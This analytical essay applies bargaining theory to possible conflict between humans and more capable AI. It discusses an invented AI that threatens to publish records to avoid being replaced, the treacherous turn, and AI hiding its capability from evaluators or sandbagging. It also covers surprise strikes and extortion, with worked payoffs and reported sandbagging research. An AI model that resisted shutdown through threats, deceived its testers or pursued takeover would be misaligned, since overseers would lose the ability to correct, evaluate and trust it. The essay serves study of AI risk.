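# Warnings, deadlines and ultimatums in bargaining between humans and more capable AI

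## What an ultimatum is, and why bargaining theory expects most conflicts to be settled

An ultimatum is a final demand joined to a deadline and a threat. Governments send them before wars, and unions before strikes. Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and political science that studies two sides who want more of the same thing and would both lose by fighting over it. It offers a way to study whether an AI system more capable than the people around it would ever send them an ultimatum, or even warn them of what it meant to do. It also covers the reverse case, in which people send the AI an ultimatum while they still can.

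In an invented case, a company runs its customer accounts through an AI system and plans to switch it off at six on Friday evening and replace it with a newer one. On Friday morning the old system writes to the two engineers in charge, "Cancel the replacement by noon, or I will publish the customer records." The message contains a demand (cancel), a deadline (noon) and a stated harm (publication). Whether it also contains a threat, in the strict sense, depends on what the system would want to do once the deadline had passed, which the engineers cannot see.

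### Threats, warnings and promises

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of this vocabulary during the Cold War, drew the line at that point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), he reserves the word "threat" for a statement that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. Suppose that once the engineers have refused, the system would gain nothing by publishing the records and would lose the stored copy of itself that the company would otherwise have kept. Then the message is a threat, and the engineers have good reason to doubt it.

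Suppose instead that the system wants the records out anyway, perhaps because its goals include exposing the company, and would hold back only in return for staying in service. Its message then describes its real incentives, which makes it what Schelling calls a warning. In his example, a landowner who tells a trespasser "I will call the police" is giving a warning, because the landowner would want to call them, while "I will shoot you" is a threat. A warning can also carry no menace, as when a developer tells a government that its next model will be able to break into a power grid's computers. A warning that the hearer believes can spare both sides an outcome neither wanted. But a warning about one's own intentions is hard to prove, since a true statement of them may look just like a false one.

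Whether a message is one or the other can depend on when the sender commits itself. If the system has already set a timer that it cannot stop, and that will stop only if its replacement is cancelled, then it committed itself before sending the message and is only telling the engineers about the timer. Schelling notes in a footnote that an announcement made after the commitment is in effect a warning.

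A threat of this kind also needs a promise, which people tend to forget. In one of Schelling's games, the victim gets 5 if nobody threatens him. If he faces a threat he believes, he gets 1 for refusing. But he gets 0 for giving in if the other player is then free to take advantage of him, so he refuses. The threat works only if the threatener adds a believable promise that raises the victim's payoff for giving in to 4. The engineers are in the victim's position. At five past noon the system will still hold the records, whatever they have done, and nothing stops it from making a second demand. Schelling counts the legal "right" to be sued among a corporation's useful privileges because it allows the corporation to make believable promises. An AI system lacks this way of making a promise believable because nobody can sue it.

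Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence explains why an ultimatum has a deadline. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he uses deterrence for threats meant to stop an act and compellence, a term he coined, for threats meant to bring one about. Deterrence needs no date because one can lay a minefield and wait for the other side to make the next move, if it ever does. To compel, one has to start something or bind oneself to start it, and the demand needs a date because otherwise the other side can always put off complying until tomorrow. The date also has to be sensible. If cancelling the replacement requires the signature of a director who is on a plane until three, a noon deadline can't be met, and a deadline of next month would leave the engineers free to ignore it.

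Compellent demands can also be unclear about how much they require. "Stop" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" has no natural end. The threatener must also be able to withhold or reverse the harm once the other side complies. Schelling gives the example of a man holding a large bomb who says he will throw it unless somebody moves. Nobody believes him until he has thrown it, and by then the damage is done. Publishing records is also irreversible, so the system loses its leverage as soon as it publishes them.

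The Friday message falls between deterrence and compellence. It sounds like deterrence because it asks people to refrain from a replacement, but the engineers have already started that replacement, and Schelling notes that getting someone to stop what he is already doing is much like compellence, especially in its timing. A system that demanded more computing power by noon would be using compellence outright. The difference matters for AI because deterrence favours whoever is content with the present arrangement, so a system that only wants to keep running has an easier demand to make than one that wants something new.

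### Who the parties can be

The simplest bargain between humans and AI has two engineers on one side and one program on the other. The AI party must have goals of its own, meaning that it steers towards some outcomes and away from others even when its operators would rather it did not. (Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended.) *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2024), which applies the theory of war to AI, allows the AI party to be a single very capable agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a company or government made up of different AI systems. The two sides could fight as two states do or as two groups inside one country, and the second would need much less organisation on the AI side.

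On the human side, the developer, the government and the public have different things to lose. A developer can receive a demand from an AI system and also warn a government about its next model. A government can tell the developer to stop a training run by March or lose its licence. The public mostly cannot sign or refuse an agreement, yet it would suffer much of the harm. Simple bargaining models treat each side as one decision-maker who bears all the losses from a fight. That is a serious simplification here, because a developer who earns the revenue from a risky model while others bear most of the risk will accept gambles that the public would reject.

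### Take it or leave it

An ultimatum is presented as a final offer, and making an offer final can itself strengthen a bargainer's position. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this and would hold out for a price near it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes $16,000 his final offer, and a seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house can only accept it. Schelling says that if both sides could bind themselves this way, at no cost and in full view of each other, the side that made the first firm offer would win.

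Game theorists have a bare version of this situation, the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests a division of some prize. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, each gets what they would have had without any agreement, which is called the disagreement point. Say the prize is 100 units, and without agreement the proposer would have 20 and the responder 30. The textbook solution works backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about the number of units accepts anything above 30. The proposer can see this, offers 31 and keeps 69. Agreement has created 50 units that would not otherwise exist, and 49 of them go to the player who spoke first. (Real people often refuse offers like that in experiments, which is one reason to doubt that humans would simply give in to a stronger AI.)

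The rules of the game don't make the stronger or cleverer side the proposer. The proposer needs a way to commit to the offer, and Schelling thought that strength and skill often work against a bargainer. A man who knocks at the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, and a sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to look as stubborn as a truly stubborn one. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that an AI system that outthinks its operators would also outbargain them.

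In war, the offer is often an action. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal theory, uses an ultimatum game in which the first mover may, for example, put soldiers into a disputed territory and be unable to withdraw them without great loss. The responder then chooses between war and appeasement. The equivalent for an AI system might be to copy itself onto outside servers before proposing terms.

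### Why fighting is the puzzle

So far the disagreement point has been a given number. When the alternative to agreement is a fight, the standard source for that number is the model in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things whoever wins, so both sides could do better by agreeing in advance to a division that reflects their chances of winning and keeping what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon asks what prevents them from doing this, and complains that most of the usual explanations, such as the absence of a world government or the growth of a rival, don't address the question.

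In his model, two sides, A and B, dispute something they can divide. A's share is a number x between 0 and 1, and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fight costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. On average, fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers a peaceful division when x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers one when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which means x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This bargaining range has width c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting is costly to at least one side.

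Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A would win a fight with probability 0.7, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so together they would lose 0.2 of the prize's value. Any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than fighting. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for just under 0.8. If B can, it will offer A just over 0.6. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a fight that costs each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

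If A is stronger, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting moves in A's favor but doesn't disappear. With the same costs and p = 0.9, A would accept only a share above 0.8, and B would give up nearly everything, because its 0.1 chance of winning the prize is offset by the 0.1 cost of fighting. The model measures costs relative to the stakes, so a side that cares intensely about the outcome has a small c even if the fight would do it great damage. An AI system with a strong preference against being replaced would therefore be hard to bargain with.

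The result depends on three assumptions. There is some true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. Both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse, so they value half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The prize is also divisible. Fearon finds none of these very demanding for states, and compares a leader who prefers the gamble to a compulsive gambler. The second assumption is less safe for AI. A system trained towards one goal that it either reaches or misses could rate every compromise as close to worthless, and would then have little to lose by gambling.

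The third assumption may hold even in the Friday case, where the company seems to have only two choices, replacing the system or keeping it. The engineers could postpone the replacement for a month, keep the old system running on smaller tasks, or store a copy. Fearon reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to allot construction contracts they could not split. Powell (2006) shows that a bargaining range exists even when the prize cannot be divided, because the two sides could toss a coin for it. Bargaining fails, in Baliga and Sjöström's summary of his point, because the loser may not honour the result.

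### Two ways for bargaining to fail

If a range of better deals nearly always exists, then wars between rational parties need an explanation, and Fearon accepts two main ones.

One is private information: a side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. If A in the earlier example believes its chance of winning is 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.4, A will not take less than 0.6 and B will not give more than 0.5, so the bargaining range disappears. In general, this happens once A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined cost of fighting, here 0.2. Two rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate, so a gap this large means that one of them knows something the other does not. That party could disclose what it knows, but the other has reason to doubt it, because a weak party would make the same claim to get a better deal. Fearon's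 explanation depends on both the hidden fact and the incentive to lie about it.

Private information can make a rational party send an ultimatum that it knows may lead to war. For illustration, suppose p is still 0.7 and A's cost of fighting is still 0.1, but A cannot tell whether fighting would cost B 0.05 or 0.3. The tougher B, with the lower cost, would give up at most 0.75, while the softer B would give up everything. If A demands 0.75, or very slightly less, either B will accept. If A demands everything, it gets 1 from the softer B but ends up in a war worth 0.6 to it with the tougher one. When the two are equally likely, demanding everything is worth 0.8 to A on average, so A does so despite an even chance of war. A does better by demanding everything whenever the probability that B is the softer type is above 37.5 per cent.

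In that example only B's cost was hidden, and a neutral mediator could have kept the peace by proposing that A take 0.7, which every version of B prefers to fighting. But Baliga and Sjöström report that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when military strength itself is hidden. The strong will fight unless they get more, and the only way to stop the weak from posing as strong is to make large claims carry some risk of war. This case is more worrying for AI, because people find it hard to measure what a system can do.

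Fearon's other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to a fight, but one side would have reason to break it later, and the other side knows this. This can happen even when neither side has private information. Suppose the engineers offer to delay the replacement by a month if the system deletes its copy of the records, and both sides would gladly accept those terms. The engineers may still suspect that the system will use the month to make another copy, and the system may suspect that the engineers will switch it off as soon as the records are gone. Either suspicion can prevent the deal. Powell traces several kinds of commitment problems to large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power.

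### The model applied to AI

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, adopts this model almost unchanged and asks whether its reasons for expecting peace would still hold if one side were an AI. He considers AI systems with three features: goals that conflict with human goals, the ability to reason about how others will respond, and roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems wouldn't endanger anyone, whatever their goals. He says strategic models would be pointless for much stronger systems, just as they are for people stepping on ant-hills.

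His version of the arithmetic makes the ant-hill remark more precise than it looks. He assumes that a fight destroys a fraction d of the prize, rather than giving each side its own loss. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A accepts any share x above p(1 − d). B accepts as long as 1 − x is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share can rise as far as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (The paper gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's value for fighting and cannot be right, because with p = 0.5 and d = 0.2 both ends would be 0.4, leaving nothing to bargain over.) The correct range in that example is 0.4 to 0.6. With p = 0.7 and the same d, it is 0.56 to 0.76. The width of the range is always d, whatever the value of p.

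So overwhelming strength is not enough to end bargaining. An AI certain to win a war that would destroy a fifth of everything it wanted should still accept four fifths and leave people the rest. Bargaining ends when the winner would lose nothing by fighting, and Goldstein assumes that the winner's losses shrink as the gap in power grows. If an AI depended on human-run power stations and chip factories, d might stay large long after p had come close to 1, and his limit to human-level power would be stricter than necessary. If it had its own power stations and factories, the ant-hill comparison would hold.

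Goldstein is pessimistic even within the range he chose. He thinks private information and commitment problems would both be unusually severe, because nobody can measure AI capabilities well and because those capabilities keep growing. He adds that the two sides would lack the shared conventions, such as borders and the protection of civilians, that have kept some human wars limited. His argument is an analogy from wars between people, and there has been no war between humans and AI to test it against. Its strength depends on how closely an AI system would resemble the rational bargainer in the model.

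People who accept most of this framework still disagree about who, if anyone, would speak first. One view is that a stronger AI would hide its strength and act without notice, because any warning would give the weaker side time to prepare. Another is that it would state its demands, because a settlement would let it keep what a fight would destroy. A third is that humans would set the deadline, because they are losing ground and their threats will weaken every year. A fourth is that when the companies building these systems warn about them, as they already do, their warnings are credible only to the extent that a false one would hurt the company.

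## The case that a stronger AI would give no warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known version of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the "treacherous turn". Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with its developers' goals, and understands that they will retrain it or switch it off if they find out. While it is weak, it does best by cooperating, which keeps it running and over time earns it more computing power and less supervision. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer needs to cooperate, and it acts without warning because a warning would only help the people who want to stop it. Until then it behaves like a system that shares its developers' goals, so the developers could learn little from years of good behaviour about which kind of system they had built.

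In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, expect current training methods to produce systems with goals that nobody chose. They also expect a system far more capable than humans to win any conflict with humanity. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable hides its intentions from the company that built it and quietly gathers resources. Making a demand wouldn't help such a system, because people could still shut it down at that stage if they knew what it was doing, and they have nothing to offer that it couldn't take later.

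By this reasoning, the system in the Friday case made a bad mistake by writing to the engineers at all. They learned from its message that they had an opponent, and they had the rest of the morning to disconnect it.

### When a surprise strike beats a demand

The strength of this argument depends on how much a warning would reduce the AI's chance of winning. Fearon's bargaining model gives a way to work this out. Suppose the AI would win with probability p_s if it struck by surprise, and with a lower probability p_w if humans had time to prepare. Fighting would reduce the AI's payoff by c_A and the humans' payoff by c_H.

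A surprise strike is then worth p_s − c_A to the AI. If the AI makes a demand instead, humans prepare, and the most they will concede is the upper end of the bargaining range, p_w + c_H. The strike beats the best demand that humans would accept when p_s − c_A is greater than p_w + c_H, which means

p_s − p_w > c_A + c_H.

So silence pays when surprise raises the AI's chance of success by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

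Suppose the prize is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the AI would succeed with probability 0.9 by surprise and 0.6 after a warning, a surprise strike is worth 0.8 to it, while warned humans would concede at most 0.7. The AI therefore does better by striking without warning than by making any demand, even one that humans are certain to accept.

Now suppose that surprise raises the chance of success only to 0.7. Striking is worth 0.6, and humans would still concede up to 0.7, so the AI could ask for 0.65. They might refuse, perhaps because they don't believe the AI or can't agree among themselves. The AI would then have to fight prepared opponents, which is worth 0.5. If humans accept with probability q, the demand is worth 0.65q + 0.5(1 − q) on average, which exceeds the 0.6 from striking when q is above two thirds.

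In the 0.9 case, both sides would prefer some deals to a surprise strike. The strike leaves humans with nothing on average (a 0.1 chance of winning, less the 0.1 cost of fighting), so they would be better off giving the AI 0.85 and keeping 0.15. The AI would be better off too, but it can't propose this deal without revealing itself. Humans could then prepare, which would raise their expected payoff from a fight to 0.3, and they would have no reason to settle for 0.15. To make the deal possible, they would have to promise in advance not to prepare, and the AI would have no reason to trust them. This is why Powell counts first-strike advantages among the commitment problems. Here the demand itself shifts power, because it cuts the AI's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.6 as soon as humans read it.

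Humans can strike without notice too, by switching the system off at night. Fearon compares two states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate later. Suppose that the AI would succeed with probability 0.9 if it struck first, but only 0.1 if humans did. Striking first is then worth 0.8 to either side, so peace would have to give each of them at least 0.8 of a prize worth 1, which is impossible.

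A first-strike advantage creates a commitment problem only if it makes the attacker more likely to win. If striking first only reduces the attacker's losses, Fearon finds that the bargaining range narrows but no commitment problem arises. If it makes both total victory and total defeat more likely but leaves the average outcome about the same, war can even become less attractive. So anyone arguing that a stronger AI would give no warning has to show that surprise would make it more likely to win, not just that it could attack quickly or with few losses.

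An AI that gives no warning can also wait before attacking, and waiting is a large part of Bostrom's story. Suppose a surprise attack would succeed with probability 0.5 now and 0.9 in a year, and that attacking again reduces the payoff by 0.1. The attack is worth 0.4 now and 0.8 in a year. If there is a probability r that the developers replace the system during the year, leaving it with nothing, waiting is worth 0.8(1 − r), which is better than attacking now if r is below one half. The system that waits in the treacherous turn therefore expects its position to improve faster than its risk of replacement grows. A system that expects to be switched off on Friday evening doesn't have this reason to wait.

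### How often surprise has mattered so much

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often large enough to rule out every peaceful settlement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds no sign that they thought this made war inevitable. They had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July. The advantage of striking first became a concern only late in the crisis, and attacking first also had political drawbacks. Fearon thinks such advantages more often make other problems worse, by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

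Only some of this reassurance carries over to AI. The powers of 1914 had decades of experience with each other and with armies that changed slowly. A new AI model might gain an advantage that no earlier model had, so peace with earlier models would be weak evidence of peace with the new one. A state that has just learned of an enemy's plans still needs weeks to mobilise, whereas a company may be able to disconnect a computer in minutes. This makes p_w very low for an AI that runs only on its developer's machines. If its chance of success were 0.5 by surprise and 0.1 after a warning, striking by surprise would be worth 0.4 and humans would concede at most 0.2, so the AI would gain more by striking than by asking.

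The Russo-Japanese War is a closer match for the AI case than 1914, because the side that struck first had also hidden how strong it was. Just before the war began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once, partly because Japanese intelligence knew Russia's weak points in the region well. Most historians believe that Japan would have accepted a compromise, and Russia might have offered one had it known how strong Japan was. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it only said that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI system that had found a flaw in its developer's security would face the same difficulty, because it could prove its strength by pointing out the flaw, but the developer would then fix it.

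### Pretending to be weak

A strong side in a negotiation usually wants its opponent to know its strength, because the opponent will then offer more. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why a strong side would sometimes hide its strength instead. He starts with China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950 the American command estimated that there were at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in North Korea, against more than 440,000 UN troops. China had moved in more than 300,000 soldiers, who hid by day and had orders to stand motionless whenever an aircraft appeared. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, and a massive Chinese counterattack defeated it.

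China wanted to keep the Americans from taking North Korea, and showing its army might have persuaded them to stop. Slantchev argues that China hid the army because the UN forces controlled the air and could have destroyed it before it fought. China therefore had to trade its chance of deterring the Americans against its strength in a war if deterrence failed.

In his model, one side makes a final demand, and the other doesn't know whether the side making it is strong or weak. If the other side refuses, it can prepare before the fighting starts, but preparing is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. To apply this to AI with illustrative numbers, suppose humans initially think a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. If they don't prepare, a strong system would win with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3. Preparing lowers these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2 but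 subtracts 0.15 from the humans' payoff. Fighting subtracts 0.05 from each side's payoff. Humans will then prepare if they think the probability that the system is strong is above 0.25.

In one equilibrium of this game (a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own), the weak system always asks for 0.5. The strong system asks for 0.8 two thirds of the time and for 0.5 otherwise. Humans turn down the small demand in a fifth of cases, and then fight unprepared because they think the system is probably weak. They turn down the large demand in 92 per cent of cases and fight prepared. Both demands are worth 0.57 to the strong system, so it has no reason to prefer either.

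If humans always accepted the small demand, the strong system would get 0.5, which is less than the 0.55 it would expect from fighting prepared humans. It makes the demand only because humans might refuse and then fight unprepared, which is worth 0.85 to it. Slantchev describes this as luring the other side into war. A modest request from an AI system would therefore be poor evidence that the system is weak.

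His model also suggests that a more dangerous AI may hide its strength less often. Suppose the strong system's chance of beating unprepared humans rises from 0.9 to 0.95, so that it gains more from deceiving them. Humans then have more to lose by being unprepared, so they prepare once the probability that the system is strong passes 0.2 instead of 0.25. To keep them from preparing, the system has to make the small demand less often, a quarter of the time instead of a third.

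In Slantchev's model, a strong side may understate its strength even when that means asking for less, but it always makes some demand. The model therefore doesn't quite support the view that a stronger AI would say nothing. That view also requires assuming that any demand at all would alarm people, which is much more plausible for an AI system than for a government. China's interests in Korea surprised nobody in 1950, but a company's engineers would learn something new about their software if it politely asked for a tenth of the company's computers.

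### Hiding ability from the people who test it

AI systems may also find it easier to hide their strength than states do. Goldstein lists seven reasons why people would find it hard to judge an AI's chances in a conflict. Many tests of AI ability are multiple-choice, and nobody knows how to turn a score on one into a probability of winning a war. There have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from, and much of the fighting might be over data and networks. Weapons designed to harm people may not damage computers. Developers can't read a system's plans from its inner workings, the system may behave differently outside the conditions they tested, and it may make decisions far faster than a person can.

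He recognises that this doesn't by itself lead to war, since the two sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He gives three reasons to think they would disagree. Humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data. People who think of AI as a tool that will always obey may put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain. Bluffing should also work better than usual when nobody has a reliable estimate to check it against, whether a system is exaggerating its strength or pretending to be weaker than it is.

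Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that even an AI with good intentions could have reason to hide its ability. He derives this from a short game added to a larger model of how humans and AI would divide resources. In the game, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned (it cares about human welfare) or misaligned. Evaluators test its ability but can't see its goals. A highly capable AI can show its ability, or accept a loss to hide it and risk detection. Humans see the test result, then either halt the AI, which gives everyone nothing, or let it continue.

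All highly capable AIs hide their ability, whatever their goals, if four conditions hold:

- Capability and alignment are independent, so knowing that an AI is capable says nothing about its goals.
- Humans would halt an AI that they knew to be highly capable.
- Highly capable AIs are not too common, so humans are still willing to continue with an AI that scores low.
- Hiding costs the AI less than (1 − η)V, where V is what it gains from continuing and η is the probability that evaluators detect the concealment.

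Suppose, again for illustration, that 30 per cent of AIs are highly capable and a fifth of all AIs are misaligned. Humans gain 1 from running a less capable AI and 2 from running a capable aligned one, but lose 18 from running a capable misaligned one. Running an AI they know is highly capable gives them an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 18, or −2, so they halt it. An AI gains 1 if it continues to run and loses 0.1 by hiding its ability, and evaluators detect a quarter of attempts to hide. A capable AI that shows its ability gets nothing, while one that hides it gets an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.1, or 0.65. An aligned AI gains at least as much from hiding, because it also values the good it would do.

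Even if humans work all of this out, they have no better response than to continue. About a quarter of the AIs with low scores are highly capable, but halting everything would give humans a payoff of zero, while continuing gives them an average of 0.25. With honest test results they would get 0.7. They also can't treat concealment as proof of bad intentions, because the aligned systems conceal their capability too. Mohseni therefore advises against any rule that halts an AI for its capability alone.

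The result could fail in several ways. With these numbers, a misaligned AI would stop hiding if evaluators detected more than nine in ten attempts. For an aligned AI that cared about both honesty and human welfare, hiding would lower its payoff by much more than 0.1, so it might not hide at all. Mohseni defines alignment only as concern for human welfare, so his result doesn't cover AIs that developers have also successfully trained to be honest. If more than 40 per cent of AIs were capable, humans would no longer be willing to continue after every low score, and the result would no longer hold.

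The second condition fits least well with how AI companies behave today. They advertise high scores and retire models that fall behind, so a model that hid its general ability would be more likely to be retired than kept. The incentive to hide applies mainly to tests for dangerous abilities, where a high score can delay a release or bring restrictions. A system might then do best by scoring high in mathematics and low on questions about breaking into computers, but that mixed profile might make evaluators suspicious.

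Bostrom expected in 2014 that a misaligned system might fail some of the harder tests on purpose. Researchers now call this sandbagging and have shown that current models can do it. Mohseni cites 2025 work by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who got language models to underperform deliberately on tests of their abilities. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported a case closer to Mohseni's game. An OpenAI model chose to give some wrong answers after it read that a high score could prevent its release. The researchers had set up the situation to test for this, so the result doesn't show how often models sandbag in ordinary use.

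Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models distinguished test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people did. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, said that this had become more common and had made testing before release less reliable. The treacherous turn requires a system that behaves differently when it believes people are watching, and these findings make such behavior more plausible than it was in 2014, though they don't show that any model is waiting for a chance to attack.

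Hiding its strength makes a system's later threats less credible, which the treacherous turn argument leaves out. A system that has scored low for a year can't easily issue an ultimatum, because people will look up the scores and doubt that it can carry out the threat. It would have to demonstrate its strength first, and so lose some of the surprise. The longer a system hides, the more it depends on its first attack succeeding.

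### Failed attacks and uncertain attackers

If one hostile system attacks and fails, people learn what they are facing, and every other hostile system loses the advantage of surprise. Suppose ten such systems are waiting, and each has an independent one in ten chance of overrating itself and attacking too early. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A system that would prefer to wait may therefore attack sooner than it would like, or offer terms while it still has the advantage of surprise.

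This also means that a period without attacks is some evidence that the systems are not hostile. Bostrom is right that good behaviour from one very careful system reveals little. But if someone starts out thinking it equally likely that all ten systems are hostile or that none is, the absence of an attack lowers the probability that they are hostile to about 26 per cent. The calculation assumes that the systems make their mistakes independently, which ten copies of one model would not do. It also assumes that they are already strong enough to be tempted to attack, because the quiet behaviour of systems that could not possibly win is no evidence either way.

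People might also misread a failed attack. They could blame it on a software fault or a human hacker, or respond by buying more AI to defend themselves. When AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, developers paused some of their work but did not abandon it. A clumsy attack might even reassure people if they concluded that the next one would be just as clumsy.

If an AI isn't confident that humans would accept its terms, a harsh response to failed attacks gives it more reason to keep obeying but no more reason to negotiate. In the example where surprise gives a 0.9 chance of success, the AI loses one time in ten if it attacks by surprise and four times in ten if it fights after humans refuse a demand. Heavier punishment for losing therefore adds more to the AI's expected losses from a refused demand than from a surprise attack.

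An AI's uncertainty about its own strength does more to favour a deal. Suppose it thinks a surprise attack would succeed with probability 0.9 if its plan is sound, and 0.5 if people have defences it doesn't know about. If it considers the two possibilities equally likely, its overall chance of success is 0.7. This is the second of the two earlier cases, where asking for 0.65 is better than striking as long as humans are likely enough to accept. An AI has good reason to be uncertain. Several of Goldstein's reasons apply to its estimates as much as to human ones, since it has no past wars to learn from either, and it can't rehearse an attack in the real world without giving itself away.

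The case for giving no warning also weakens as an AI becomes strong enough to win whether or not people are ready. The table uses the same costs of 0.1 for each side and three illustrative levels of AI strength.

| AI's strength | Chance of success by surprise | Chance after a warning | Value of a surprise strike | Most that warned humans would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
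| Strong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Overwhelming | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only the strong AI in the middle row does better by striking than by making a demand that humans would accept. The weak AI gains too little from surprise, and the overwhelming one gains nothing, since it would win even if it announced its intentions a month ahead. The overwhelming AI could demand everything and avoid the losses of fighting. If it would lose nothing by fighting, as in Goldstein's ant-hill comparison, it would have no reason to prefer either course.

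Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with systems in the bottom row, where an AI might say nothing because it had nothing to gain by talking. But in their story, Sable first has to pass through the middle row, where it can lose and has to judge its own chances without much evidence.

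## The case that a stronger AI would state its demands

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AI systems with goals unlike ours would rather make a deal with people than fight them. He made the argument in comments on a forum post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which introduced a paper of the same name by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Dung expects a misaligned AI that could disempower humanity to try to do so, because control helps with almost any goal. Barnett replied that any two parties who can talk to each other usually lose more by war than by trade, whatever they want.

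Fearon's bargaining model applies even if neither side has any goodwill toward the other. Economists often assume that people, firms and countries care nothing for strangers, yet Barnett points out that their models rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs. He adds that one could pick out many groups of people, each owning more than 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and these groups don't attack everyone else. He admits this is largely because they don't act as a group, but he thinks AI systems might not either.

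Barnett also finds that people accept this reasoning in other cases. Most of those he asks expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds copied onto computers, to keep trading with ordinary people after becoming far more capable. When he asks why AI should be different, they say those beings would share human values, but shared values play no part in the models.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in the same discussion that the two sides might disagree about who would win. In his example, the AI side gives itself a 99 per cent chance and humans give themselves 50 per cent. They could then settle only if their combined losses from a fight would be at least 49 per cent of the prize's value. Barnett accepted that human misjudgement could start a war with AI, but he did not think this was the most likely outcome, because people misjudge each other all the time and most of the world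 is at peace. Dai thought that people would make bigger mistakes about AI, because they can learn from many past wars between humans but from none with AI.

### Peace on bad terms

Even if Barnett is right that an AI would negotiate, its terms could be terrible. He thinks humans may well end up with less than 1 per cent of the world's income. He considers that acceptable if they live well in absolute terms, and regards it as more or less the default.

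An AI that was certain to win, and would lose only 1 per cent of the prize by fighting, would concede at most that 1 per cent. That might be a lot if the prize is a galaxy, but very little if it is the Earth. Even if everyone alive lived as close together as people do in Bangladesh, they would occupy about 4 per cent of the world's land, four times what the AI would concede.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a sharper objection in the comments on a later post by Barnett, *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He imagines an AI that has a contract with people who are managing their part of it badly. The AI could expect to double its wealth by releasing a pathogen that killed them, even allowing for a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. By Fearon's logic, both sides would prefer a bargain in which the people hand over the money and the AI doesn't release the pathogen, which Byrnes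 says is normally called extortion.

Byrnes doubts that such a bargain would prevent the pandemic. An AI might be able to profit from secretly starting one without being able to threaten one publicly. And if people met the demand, the same AI or another could come back five minutes later and ask for far more. He expects the terms to get worse as the AI side has less to lose from war and humans have less to offer, until the AI offers people a painless death if they don't resist, which both sides would still prefer to a war.

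Barnett granted that extortion could happen, but argued that it wouldn't leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth that people could still retire comfortably. He said he had not fully defended this claim. It matters most here, and whether it holds depends on how the two sides bargain and what humans could do if the talks failed.

### Haggling or a final offer

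Barnett writes of trade and compromise, which sounds more like haggling than an ultimatum. The economist Ariel Rubinstein set out the standard model of haggling in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two sides take turns proposing how to divide the surplus, which is what they gain by agreeing. A side that refuses an offer makes a counter-offer in the next round. Each side's discount factor measures how much it loses by waiting. With a factor of 0.95, a share in the next round is worth 95 per cent of the same share now.

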